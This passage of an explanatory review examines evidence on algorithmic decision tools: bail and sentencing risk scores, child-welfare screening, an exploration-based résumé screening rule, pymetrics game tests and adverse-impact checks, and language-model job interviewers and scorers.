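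The Kentucky evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The recommendation came from a statute, and judges may have thought they ought to do what the legislature wanted. They also had to give a reason for overriding it, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Either way, whoever sets the threshold for a recommendation has some control over how lenient a court is, even if the risk scores stay the same.

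Judges often did not follow the recommendations. According to an issue brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The release rate probably rose less than the use of bail without cash because many defendants had already been getting released by paying bail.

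### Unequal use of the same recommendation

A uniform recommendation can widen a racial gap if officials follow it more often for one group. Albright (2024), in a March draft of the Kentucky paper, estimated that the recommendation raised the use of bail without cash by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate ratings received bail without cash about equally often, but afterwards their rates differed by 10 points.

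Most of this came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, and once Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The state as a whole could therefore become more unequal even if each judge treated everyone in their own courtroom alike.

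The April 2025 version no longer reports these results and uses race only as a control variable. It does not withdraw or correct the earlier estimates, but they should now count as preliminary.

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced risk scores to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. According to a 2019 abstract of the study, people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but judges were systematically lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Another 2019 abstract reports that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants than for Black defendants.

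Judges' leniency towards the young may reflect an omitted payoff, meaning a goal that the risk score leaves out, rather than a mistake about risk. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy because young people may be less to blame for what they do. No similar principle justifies letting white defendants benefit more than others from the same recommendation.

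### Child-protection staff in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool searches county records about the family and gives a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the county will later remove the child from home. The screener also knows what the caller alleged, which the tool does not use.

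Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of screening decisions and interviewed staff for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the county had followed the algorithm alone, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than those about white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Staff said they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for information the tool lacked.

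An earlier technical fault, which made the tool show some incorrect scores, allowed a more direct test of automation bias. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They must have been using other information that helped them recognise bad scores.

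A smaller racial gap is not enough to show that decisions improved. The tool predicts removal from home, which, like arrest, depends on the authorities' decisions. If the agency removes Black children too readily, staff who discount the score are correcting an error. But if the score accurately reflects the danger, discounting it could leave Black children in unsafe homes. To tell which is happening, researchers need a measure of harm that depends less on the agency's decisions.

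Grimon and Mills (2025) used hospital records for this purpose in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado. Staff saw the score for only some reports. Access to the tool reduced child injuries and narrowed racial gaps in the agency's involvement with families. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score let staff concentrate on other features of the report, and the improvement did not seem to come from following the score closely.

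The Allegheny and Colorado studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared Allegheny staff who had the tool with the algorithm alone, and found that staff reduced the algorithm's racial gap. Grimon and Mills compared Colorado staff who had the tool with staff who did not, and found that the tool reduced the racial gap in staff decisions. Both findings can be right if people and algorithm together produce smaller gaps than either does separately. No single study has shown this for staff alone, the algorithm alone and the two together in one place, and the two agencies may differ in ways that matter. Only the Colorado trial provides randomised evidence that children were safer.

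### When a combination beats the better partner

The wider evidence on combining people with algorithms is less encouraging than these studies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. For example, people might be right 70 percent of the time, the AI 80 percent, and the two together 77 percent.

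On average, combinations of people and AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone, a small but statistically significant loss. Combining them tended to produce a gain when people were better than the AI and a loss when the AI was better. Someone who is good at a task is probably also better at recognising the AI's mistakes. Combinations did worse on decisions than on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text.

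The AI systems in these experiments are now old. As AI becomes more accurate, human overrides will tend to reduce accuracy on more tasks, unless the person has information the AI lacks. Many experiments also gave the person and the AI the same information, so the person had little to add. A call screener who has heard the allegation has more to add.

Later work supports dividing the cases between people and the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI seemed confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest, along with its prediction. Nearly all of the gain came from automating the confident cases,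 and showing people the prediction in the others added very little.

Analysis of the New York bail data led to a similar division, in which the algorithm would decide the clearest cases and judges would decide the doubtful ones. This division would not suit every court. In the mid-Atlantic city, better and weaker judges overrode the score at about the same points on the risk scale, so restricting overrides to borderline cases would not have separated good overrides from bad ones.

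### What makes an override informative

An override can improve on a well-fitted score only if the person has relevant information that the score leaves out, such as the allegation in a phone call or a pretrial officer's warning. Extra information does not guarantee a better decision. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification, and another in which doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medication less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more. An agency can check whether overrides for a stated reason, such as an officer's warning, lead to better outcomes than following the score would have.

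The person must also be able to ignore facts that are vivid but uninformative. The two groups of judges differed most clearly in this ability. An agency could reduce the influence of such facts without replacing anyone, either by leaving race and missing telephone numbers out of the report or by having a second official review any decision, made soon after a shocking case, to detain a low-risk defendant.

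Judges rarely get feedback, and it is the condition with the least direct evidence. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular reports on released defendants who committed misconduct, including facts the algorithm did not use. Reports on failures alone could make judges harsher, since memorable cases of this kind already mislead the weaker judges. Judges would also need to hear about the defendants they released who came back to court and stayed out of trouble. No court in these studies has tested whether such feedback improves weaker judges' decisions.

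## Screening job applicants with résumé algorithms and game-based tests

An employer that rejects a résumé never finds out how good the applicant would have been. A screening rule fitted to past hires therefore has the least evidence about the kinds of applicants the firm has rarely interviewed. Li and colleagues used a Fortune 500 company's records to test a rule that gives extra credit to applicants whose prospects are uncertain, so that the firm interviews some of them and learns from the results. They estimate that the rule would have nearly tripled the share of interviewees who were hired and more than doubled the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic. An ordinary prediction rule would have raised the hiring rate slightly more, but would have cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half.

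The algorithms that employers actually use are harder to judge. Records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games, show large racial gaps for some jobs, and these gaps disappear in the overall averages. But no one knows how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants.

### Choosing whom to interview

Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications to a firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants on the résumé alone, and the firm hired only one in ten of the people it interviewed. Interviews took skilled staff away from other work, so the firm had good reason to want a better way of choosing whom to interview.

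The recruiters did not meet the applicants at this stage. They decided based on what each person had entered in an online form, and the researchers had nearly all of that information. Information that only the decision-maker saw should therefore matter much less here than at a bail hearing.

Li and colleagues fitted their rules to applications from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on 39,947 applications from January 2018 onwards. Each rule had to choose as many interviewees per month as the recruiters did. The test was a simulation on old records and did not affect who was interviewed.

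The rules were trained to predict whether the firm would hire an applicant after an interview, so they could be trained only on people who had been interviewed. Some vendors instead train their programs to predict whether the recruiter will interview an applicant, or count everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. Both approaches use every application on file, but they also train the program to repeat the recruiters' mistakes.

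### The bonus for uncertainty

In supervised learning, a program fits a formula to past cases with known outcomes and uses it to predict new ones. This study used a logistic regression that drops inputs of little predictive value. It scores an applicant with recorded facts $x$ by the estimated chance of being hired, $\hat p(x)$, and the firm interviews the people with the highest scores. The model's AUC was 0.64, so it was only moderately good at predicting which interviewees the firm would hire.

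Computer scientists illustrate the weakness of this approach with a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. The gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) or try the others (exploration). A gambler who only exploits may never discover a better machine. Similarly, a firm that interviews only the applicants with the best predicted prospects may never discover that it has underrated some group.

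Li and colleagues' alternative is an upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$s(x) = \hat p(x) + \alpha B(x), \qquad B(x) = \sqrt{(x-\bar x)'\,V^{-1}(x-\bar x)}.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average of the recorded facts in the training data, and $V$ grows with the number of past cases and with how much they vary. The bonus $B(x)$ is therefore large for applicants unlike those the firm has interviewed. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. Li and colleagues set it to 1.96, which makes the score roughly the top of a 95 percent confidence interval for the applicant's chance of being hired.

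Suppose the form records only whether an applicant has a theatre degree, and that 100 of the firm's 2,500 past interviewees had that degree. Then $x$ is 1 for theatre graduates and 0 for everyone else, $\bar x = 0.04$, and $V = 2{,}500 \times 0.04 \times 0.96 = 96$. The bonus term is $0.96/\sqrt{96} = 0.098$ for a theatre graduate and $0.04/\sqrt{96} = 0.004$ for anyone else.

| | Computing graduate | Theatre graduate |
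|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of being hired | 15% | 10% |
| Score with the bonus | $0.15 + 1.96 \times 0.004 = 0.158$ | $0.10 + 1.96 \times 0.098 = 0.292$ |
| Score after interviews with 600 more theatre graduates, a tenth of whom the firm hires | 0.169 | 0.165 |

Supervised learning would choose the computing graduate. The exploration rule first chooses the theatre graduate, then switches once the firm has interviewed enough theatre graduates to be fairly sure that 10 percent is right. If the firm had hired a quarter of those 600 instead, the prediction for theatre graduates would have risen, and the rule would have kept choosing them because of their record.

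The formula is not designed to increase diversity. A white applicant with an unusual career can receive a large bonus, and on average Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses than others.

### Who would have got the interviews

The table compares the two rules with the recruiters over the 16 months from January 2018. The hiring rates for the rules are estimates because many of the applicants they selected never had an interview.

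| | All applicants | Recruiters' choices | Supervised learning | Exploration rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired, among those chosen | | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Li and colleagues call the exploration rule a Pareto improvement on the recruiters because it raises both the hiring rate and minority representation. This holds for those two goals but not for every group, since nearly all the extra interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants came at the expense of Asian applicants, whose share fell by 14 percentage points.

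Both rules used each applicant's race and sex, and an employer that did this would risk breaking the law. Li and colleagues therefore also ran the exploration rule without that information. The Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' figure, while the Asian share rose to 63 percent and the white share fell to 23 percent. The hiring rate dropped only slightly. When the rule included race, being Asian was a common trait that reduced an applicant's bonus. Without race, the rule gave more weight to the less common schools and jobs on many Asian applicants' résumés.

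Li and colleagues also tried supervised learning with a quota that made the racial mix of interviewees match that of applicants in each batch of 100. The estimated hiring rate was only about 10 percent. They blame the rigid timetable, since strong applicants from a small group don't arrive evenly across batches, but that can't be the whole explanation. Black and Hispanic applicants filled 19 percent of the places. If the firm had hired none of them and the other choices had stayed as good as before, the rate would still have been about 26 percent. Unless the estimate is noisy, choices among white and Asian applicants, whose shares the quota also fixed in every batch, must have become worse too. An employer that applied a quota over a whole year might do much better.

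### Estimating the missing outcomes

The hiring rates of 27 and 32 percent depend on how one estimates the results of interviews that never took place. This is the selective labels problem again, and Li and colleagues approached it in three ways.

One comparison looked only at applicants who had been interviewed. The researchers trained a model to predict whom recruiters would interview, much like the "predicted judge" in the New York bail study. This model and the exploration rule then each picked the half of the interviewees they rated highest. The firm had hired 17 percent of the people whom only the exploration rule picked, but 6 percent of those whom only the predicted recruiter picked. These are actual hiring outcomes. However, the recruiters had already rejected most applicants, and they may have been good at spotting the hopeless ones, which this comparison doesn't measure.

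Li and colleagues had no hiring outcomes for applicants who weren't interviewed, so they gave more weight to interviewees who resembled those applicants. Suppose the exploration rule chooses 100 people with a certain kind of résumé, of whom the recruiters interviewed ten and the firm hired two. Each of the ten counts as ten people, so the estimate is 20 hires among the 100. This method produced the figures of 27 and 32 percent. It works only if the 90 people without interviews were as good as the ten with them, but recruiters had some information that the data lacked. For example, they could see which university an applicant had attended, while the data gave only its rank and region.

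Li and colleagues tested that assumption using the random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could recognise good applicants from details missing in the data, strict recruiters, who interviewed only their favourites, should have had a higher share of their interviewees hired. Their share was no higher, which is good evidence that recruiters had no useful private information.

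The random assignment also allowed a third estimate, for applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5 percent of those with high exploration scores and 6.3 percent of those with low ones. The gap is in the same direction as the other results but is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence for large gains therefore comes from the other two methods.

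### The firm's own decisions as the target

All of these estimates judge applicants' quality by the firm's hiring decisions. After the interviews, a group of employees graded each candidate on technical skills, communication and "cultural fit", then voted on whether to make an offer. If interviewers marked down Black candidates unfairly, a rule trained to predict hiring would rate Black applicants as poor prospects.

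If interviewers are biased against Black applicants, exploration would not solve the problem. It would send them more Black applicants, they would reject too many, and the rule would lower its predictions for similar applicants. A bonus for uncertainty can correct a shortage of data about a group, but not bias in the outcome the rule is trained to predict. During the 16-month test, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants chosen by the exploration rule did not fall, so the firm seems to have hired enough of them to keep the rule's predictions from dropping.

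Applicants count as hired only if they accept the offer, so a rule that predicts hiring may favour people with few alternatives. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis predicting offers instead and found the same pattern. Supervised learning reduced the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees to below 2 percent, and the exploration rule raised it to about 15 percent.

Employers presumably want someone who will do the job well, but there is little data on job performance. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for 180 of the people hired. Those whom recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get a top rating. People who scored higher under the two rules tended to get better ratings, but the relationship was statistically significant only for the versions trained on offers. These results give no sign that recruiters were passing over easy hires to find better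 workers, though the ratings are managers' opinions and may share the interviewers' biases.

### How long the gains would last

Some of the uncertain applicants selected through exploration turn out to be weak, which may explain why the exploration rule's hiring rate was 5 points lower than that of supervised learning. In principle, better predictions should make up for this later. The two rates were about equal by the end of the test, but the estimates were too noisy to establish a trend, and Li and colleagues found no sign that either rule had learned much in 16 months.

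They therefore simulated a larger change, in which Black applicants became steadily better during 2018 until the firm would hire every one of them. The exploration rule detected the improvement much sooner than supervised learning, because supervised learning selected almost no Black applicants for interviews. When they instead simulated a decline in the quality of a minority group's applicants, the exploration rule soon cut that group's interviews sharply. The rule gives people a chance to prove themselves but, unlike a quota, does not guarantee them a share of interviews.

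The test may also have kept the bonuses high for too long. If the exploration rule chose 50 theatre graduates but the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, the rule could learn from only five results. In live use it would learn from all 50, and the bonus would shrink faster. The 24.3 percent is therefore a poor guide to the share a firm would see after several years.

### Game-based tests at 156 employers

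Employers that used pymetrics sent applicants to its website to play 12 or 16 short games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

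For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from randomly chosen people in its database, based on how they played the games. The model therefore measured how similar applicants were to current staff, and the training included no information on whether those staff were good at the job. The models recommended applicants who scored 0.5 or more, and about 42 percent of applications scored lower. Bommasani and colleagues could not see employers' final decisions, but they count these applications as rejections because an employer with some 2,400 applications per position was unlikely to look at them again.

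A game reveals less about a person's background than a résumé does, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model before use. Outside researchers paid by the company checked seven models and found that training did include a constraint on these differences. But a model that meets the constraint in training may still produce unequal results in use, because applicants may differ from the people the company tested it on.

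### The four-fifths rule

The usual American check for such differences comes from federal guidelines of 1978. It uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}.$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible "adverse impact". It does not prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the test serves a real business need.

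With few applicants, a low ratio can easily arise by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also required statistical significance. If the two groups have $n_g$ and $n_{\max}$ applicants and a combined selection rate of $q$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{s_{\max}-s_g}{\sqrt{q(1-q)/n_{\max} + q(1-q)/n_g}},$$

and it must be at least 1.96. Suppose an employer selects 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.5 and $z$ is 3.1, so the job fails the check. With 4 of 20 and 8 of 20 the ratio is the same, but $z$ is only 1.4 and the difference could be luck.

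The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. According to OPM, the US government's personnel office, a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 called the guidelines unlawful. The rule is still useful as a measure, whatever its legal status.

### Why the overall figures passed

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants relative to white applicants was 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar figures and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

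An average over many jobs can hide large gaps in some of them. Take two jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Job 2 | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 1 (most selected group) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 0.91 |

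The combined ratio looks fine even though Black applicants to Job 1 had half the chance of white applicants. How Black applicants to Job 2 were treated does not help those who applied to Job 1. If Job 1 is in finance and Job 2 is in a warehouse, the combined ratio also hides a difference in the kind of work open to each group.

Pooling can also produce the opposite mistake. Suppose one job has a selection rate of 20 percent and another has a rate of 80 percent, with no difference between Black and white applicants in either job. If three-quarters of Black applicants and a quarter of white applicants apply for the more selective job, the combined selection rates are 35 percent for Black applicants and 65 percent for white applicants. The pooled ratio is then 0.54, even though the ratio within each job is 1.

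Bommasani and colleagues therefore checked each position separately, where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. This left 772 positions for the comparison involving Black applicants. After a statistical correction for testing so many positions at once, the model had an adverse impact on Black applicants at 82 of them, or 10.6 percent. Without the correction, the number is 136. The model had an adverse impact on Asian applicants at 5.3 percent of positions, and on Hispanic and white applicants at less than 1 percent. Few positions showed an adverse impact by sex.

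The failing positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black people and 15 percent of those from Asian people. If the models at these positions had recommended both groups as often as the most selected group, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people. Most applicants did not report their race, so the true numbers are probably higher.

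This matters for any law that relies on audits. New York City requires employers to have hiring algorithms audited for bias, but the city's worked example seems to merge data from many employers. An audit done that way could miss every gap in the table above.

On the same measure, Li and colleagues' figures imply that the Fortune 500 firm's recruiters interviewed Black and Hispanic applicants at 0.60 times the rate of white applicants. Supervised learning would have lowered this ratio to 0.22. The exploration rule would have selected Black and Hispanic applicants at the highest rate, white applicants at 0.63 times that rate and Asian applicants at 0.40 times. These ratios pool all the firm's jobs and may be misleading for the reason just given, but an employer that adopted the exploration rule in this form could expect complaints from white and Asian applicants.

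### Rejection by every employer

An applicant rejected by one employer can normally try another, but this helps less if both employers use the same algorithm. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Its main danger for applicants is "systemic rejection", in which every employer they apply to rejects them.

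Suppose two employers each reject 40 percent of applicants. If their decisions are independent, both will reject $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16$ percent of the people who apply to both. If they use the same model, both will reject 40 percent. Each employer turns away as many people as before, but the rejections now fall on the same people. For $k$ employers with selection rates $s_1, \dots, s_k$, independence implies that the share rejected everywhere is

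$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k).$$

Bommasani and colleagues compared this baseline with results for people who applied for several pymetrics positions. For every number of applications, they found more systemic rejection than expected from the baseline. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent failed at all four, compared with about 3 percent if the decisions had been independent and made at the average rejection rate. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten, 4 percent (about 20 people) failed every time, which would have been extremely rare if the decisions had been independent.

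In some cases the cause was a shared model, since 42 models served more than one company. Far more often, each employer had its own model, but all the models used the same game results, which pymetrics kept and reused for 330 days. Someone who played badly because they were tired would have that result used in every application they made through pymetrics during that time.

A flaw in a shared algorithm affects an applicant at every firm that uses it, but human bias can vary from one employer to the next. In the audit experiment by Kline and colleagues, a minority of firms did much of the discriminating, so an applicant who met a biased firm still had a good chance of finding a fairer one. Noise also helps applicants who try repeatedly, since a recruiter's bad mood at one firm has no effect on the next. But human biases are not always independent, and recruiters who all hold the same prejudice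 will also keep rejecting the same people.

Bommasani and colleagues tested this contrast with the data from that audit experiment, where all employers rejected the same applicant about as often as expected if their decisions were statistically independent. They suggest that the extra systemic rejection may be a distinctive feature of centralised algorithms. But the comparison is limited because the audit used fictitious résumés designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and human recruiters will tend to reject the weakest ones even if they never confer. This could explain some of the systemic rejection at pymetrics, but nobody can tell how much without a measure of applicants' quality.

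Few applicants seem to be rejected everywhere. When pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, every one of them got at least 52 recommendations. Real applicants apply for far fewer jobs. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied to positions that attracted the same applicants as their own, they needed about 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere to 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation from pymetrics also only meant that a recruiter might look at the application.

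### The missing comparison with people

The pymetrics records contain no human decisions on the same applicants, so they cannot show whether the games made hiring more or less fair. Stanford HAI's public summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, goes too far in stating that the tools "increase racial bias". The study found racial gaps, but it had no baseline to show whether the tools had increased them.

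The available human figures are poor substitutes. Bommasani and colleagues mention that 7 percent of the positions in the audit by Kline and colleagues discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names, compared with 10.6 percent of positions at pymetrics. But the audit compared equally qualified applicants, while an impact ratio compares everyone who applied, so a gap at pymetrics may partly reflect differences in what the games measure. The recruiters' ratio of 0.60 at the Fortune 500 firm is worse than the overall 0.90 at pymetrics, but those recruiters accepted about one applicant in 18, while more than half of applicants passed the games. A stricter cut-off usually lowers the impact ratio even when the gap between the groups' scores stays the same.

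An employer could find out whether recruiters or the games screen applicants better for its own jobs by randomly assigning applicants to one or the other, then comparing who passed and how well the people it hired did the work.

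## Language models as interviewers, résumé screeners and judges

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can interview people, score them or decide their cases. The strongest evidence in their favour is about interviewing. In a randomised experiment with about 67,000 job applications, human recruiters made every hiring decision, but applicants interviewed by an AI received more offers than those interviewed by a person, and more of them were still in the job a month later. When scoring résumés, one model from 2023 favoured white and male names, while many later ones favour Black and female names. In simulated court cases, models have followed the law more closely than judges did, which is an improvement only if the judges had no good reason to depart from it.

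Employers and courts can use a language model without training it on their own records. The model's tendencies come from the text and feedback its developer trained it on, so a bias can appear, disappear or reverse when the developer releases a new version.

### AI interviews for call-centre jobs

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between 7 March and 7 June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applications to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The AI spoke to applicants by phone, told them it was an AI, and followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test.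 A human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

| Per 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

Offers rose by 12 percent, job starts by 18 percent and employment after a month by 17 percent, all far more than chance would explain. When the researchers asked the firm's recruiters to guess the results, only 15 percent predicted more offers after AI interviews, and 36 percent predicted fewer.

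Among applicants who accepted an offer, 73 percent of those interviewed by AI started work, compared with 69 percent of the others. This suggests that recruiters did not make more offers simply by lowering their standards, since the extra hires should then have dropped out more often.

The gain in retention came entirely before the first day of work. About 82 percent of the people who started in each group stayed for a month. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6 percent gain in retention among people who had started the job, but that figure is for everyone who accepted an offer. Jabarian adds in a later Chicago Booth Review video, *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, that the retention gain lasted up to four months and that the two groups were equally productive.

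### Consistency and other explanations

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it was more consistent. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Applicants also had more back-and-forth with the AI, which in the human interviews was associated with getting an offer. In the paper's latest version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) call this "controlled variance", meaning that the AI keeps to a common structure but still responds to each applicant. If every recruiter asks different questions, the differences between two interviews partly reflect the recruiters. This adds noise to the information, which does harm even if whoever later reads the interview judges it perfectly.

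The explanation is plausible, but the experiment randomised whether a human or an AI conducted the interview, not how consistent the interview was, and the groups differed in other ways. Human recruiters ended many more interviews early because the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough to the office, which lowers the number of topics covered without losing much useful information. Recruiters also judged the applicants they had interviewed themselves, whereas in the AI group they judged interviews they had taken no part in. Some of the benefit may come from separating interviewing from judging, which a firm could also do by assigning them to two people.

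Speed may also have helped. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, applicants could book AI interviews sooner, and in this market good applicants often apply to several recruitment firms at once. To isolate the effect of consistency, the firm would need a group of human interviewers who followed the AI's script strictly and left the decision to a colleague.

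The AI interviewer also had drawbacks. About 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7 percent of the interviews had technical faults. Recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as their own, eWeek reports. They also gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test after AI interviews.

Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm after the study ended. The firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.

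### Reports of discrimination and the choice of interviewer

In a survey, 3.3 percent of applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 6.0 percent after a human one. Only 14 percent of those invited completed the survey, and it measured how applicants felt they were treated, not whether recruiters made fairer decisions.

People's perception of bias can vary even when their outcomes are the same. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), 215 people took part in a simulated job interview with a lifelike AI avatar, and the researchers then rejected all of them. Participants perceived more ethnic bias when the avatar's race differed from their own.

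When applicants could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI. They had lower test scores than those who chose a person, so an employer could treat the choice as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a mathematical model in which employers that do this hire better workers, but weaker applicants do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

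### AI interview reports for software jobs

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied an AI that interviews job candidates and rates them. Two of the four authors work at micro1, which developed the AI. The interview takes 30 to 40 minutes, and the AI then produces a report rating the candidate on each skill the job requires.

One experiment involved 1,108 applicants for four kinds of software job, all of whom had completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to one of two groups of recruiters. Both groups saw the résumé and an automated résumé score, but only one saw the AI report. A hiring manager then interviewed the 140 finalists without knowing which group had chosen them. The manager passed 46 percent of the finalists chosen with the report and 29 percent of those chosen without it.

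The gap of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5 points, so the true gain could be very small or twice as large. Each recruiter also worked in only one group, so the recruiters with the report may just have been better at their job.

The gain most likely came from using the interview to check what applicants claimed. Recruiters who had the report chose people with slightly weaker résumés but stronger demonstrated skills. In a second experiment, 21 percent of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill on their résumé but showed no knowledge of it. An outside expert who read 60 transcripts agreed with 96 percent of the AI's judgements about whether an applicant had shown a skill.

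That second experiment tested the interview as part of ordinary hiring for a junior programming job, with 34,493 applicants. The hiring manager passed 19 of the 35 finalists from the AI group and 12 of the 35 from the ordinary process. With so few finalists, this gap could be due to chance.

Three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview in either experiment did not complete it. In the second experiment, recruiters in practice considered only those who did, so they were selecting partly for motivation. Aka and colleagues estimate that the interview took about 53 hours of applicants' time for every hour it saved recruiters.

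Passing another interview is also a limited measure of success. Aka and colleagues had no data on how well the people hired performed, whereas Jabarian and Henkel could follow people into the job.

### Who drops out of automated interviews

Applicants may have avoided micro1's interview because it was long, because they disliked talking to an AI, or because they had other options. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) separated some of these reasons in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. In spring 2024 they advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. The experiment measures which applicants continued, so it can't show whether anyone was deterred from applying.

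| Next step | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 85% |
| Live video interview with a person | 68% |
| Record answers alone, to be scored later | 40% |

The recorded format caused most of the drop in completion. Telling applicants that an AI rather than a person would score their recording lowered completion by only 3 points, which could be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered it by 6 points.

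Avery and colleagues found that women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, though equally likely to click the link to confirm their interest. They found no similar difference by race. The recorded format did not just screen out weak applicants, since only 41 percent of those with a university degree completed a recorded interview, compared with 67 percent for a live one.

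In a separate experiment, 606 people with relevant skills imagined receiving one of the two invitations. Those invited to record their answers thought the process was less fair. They also thought the employer had invited more of their competitors, which would make the effort less worthwhile. Few applicants in the Philippines refused to speak to the AI, but that AI could respond to what they said. An employer worried about losing applicants should therefore consider the format of the interview as carefully as whether to involve an AI.

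### Scoring recorded interviews

Avery and colleagues also compared AI and human scores for the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The AI was a commercial tool built on RoBERTa, an older language model that converts text into numbers. The vendor had fitted its scoring formula to more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated. The tool scored only the transcripts, while four professional recruiters watched or listened to the recordings.

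| Share of the top-scoring quarter | Human recruiters | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 37% | 52% |
| Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented groups | 30% | 37% |

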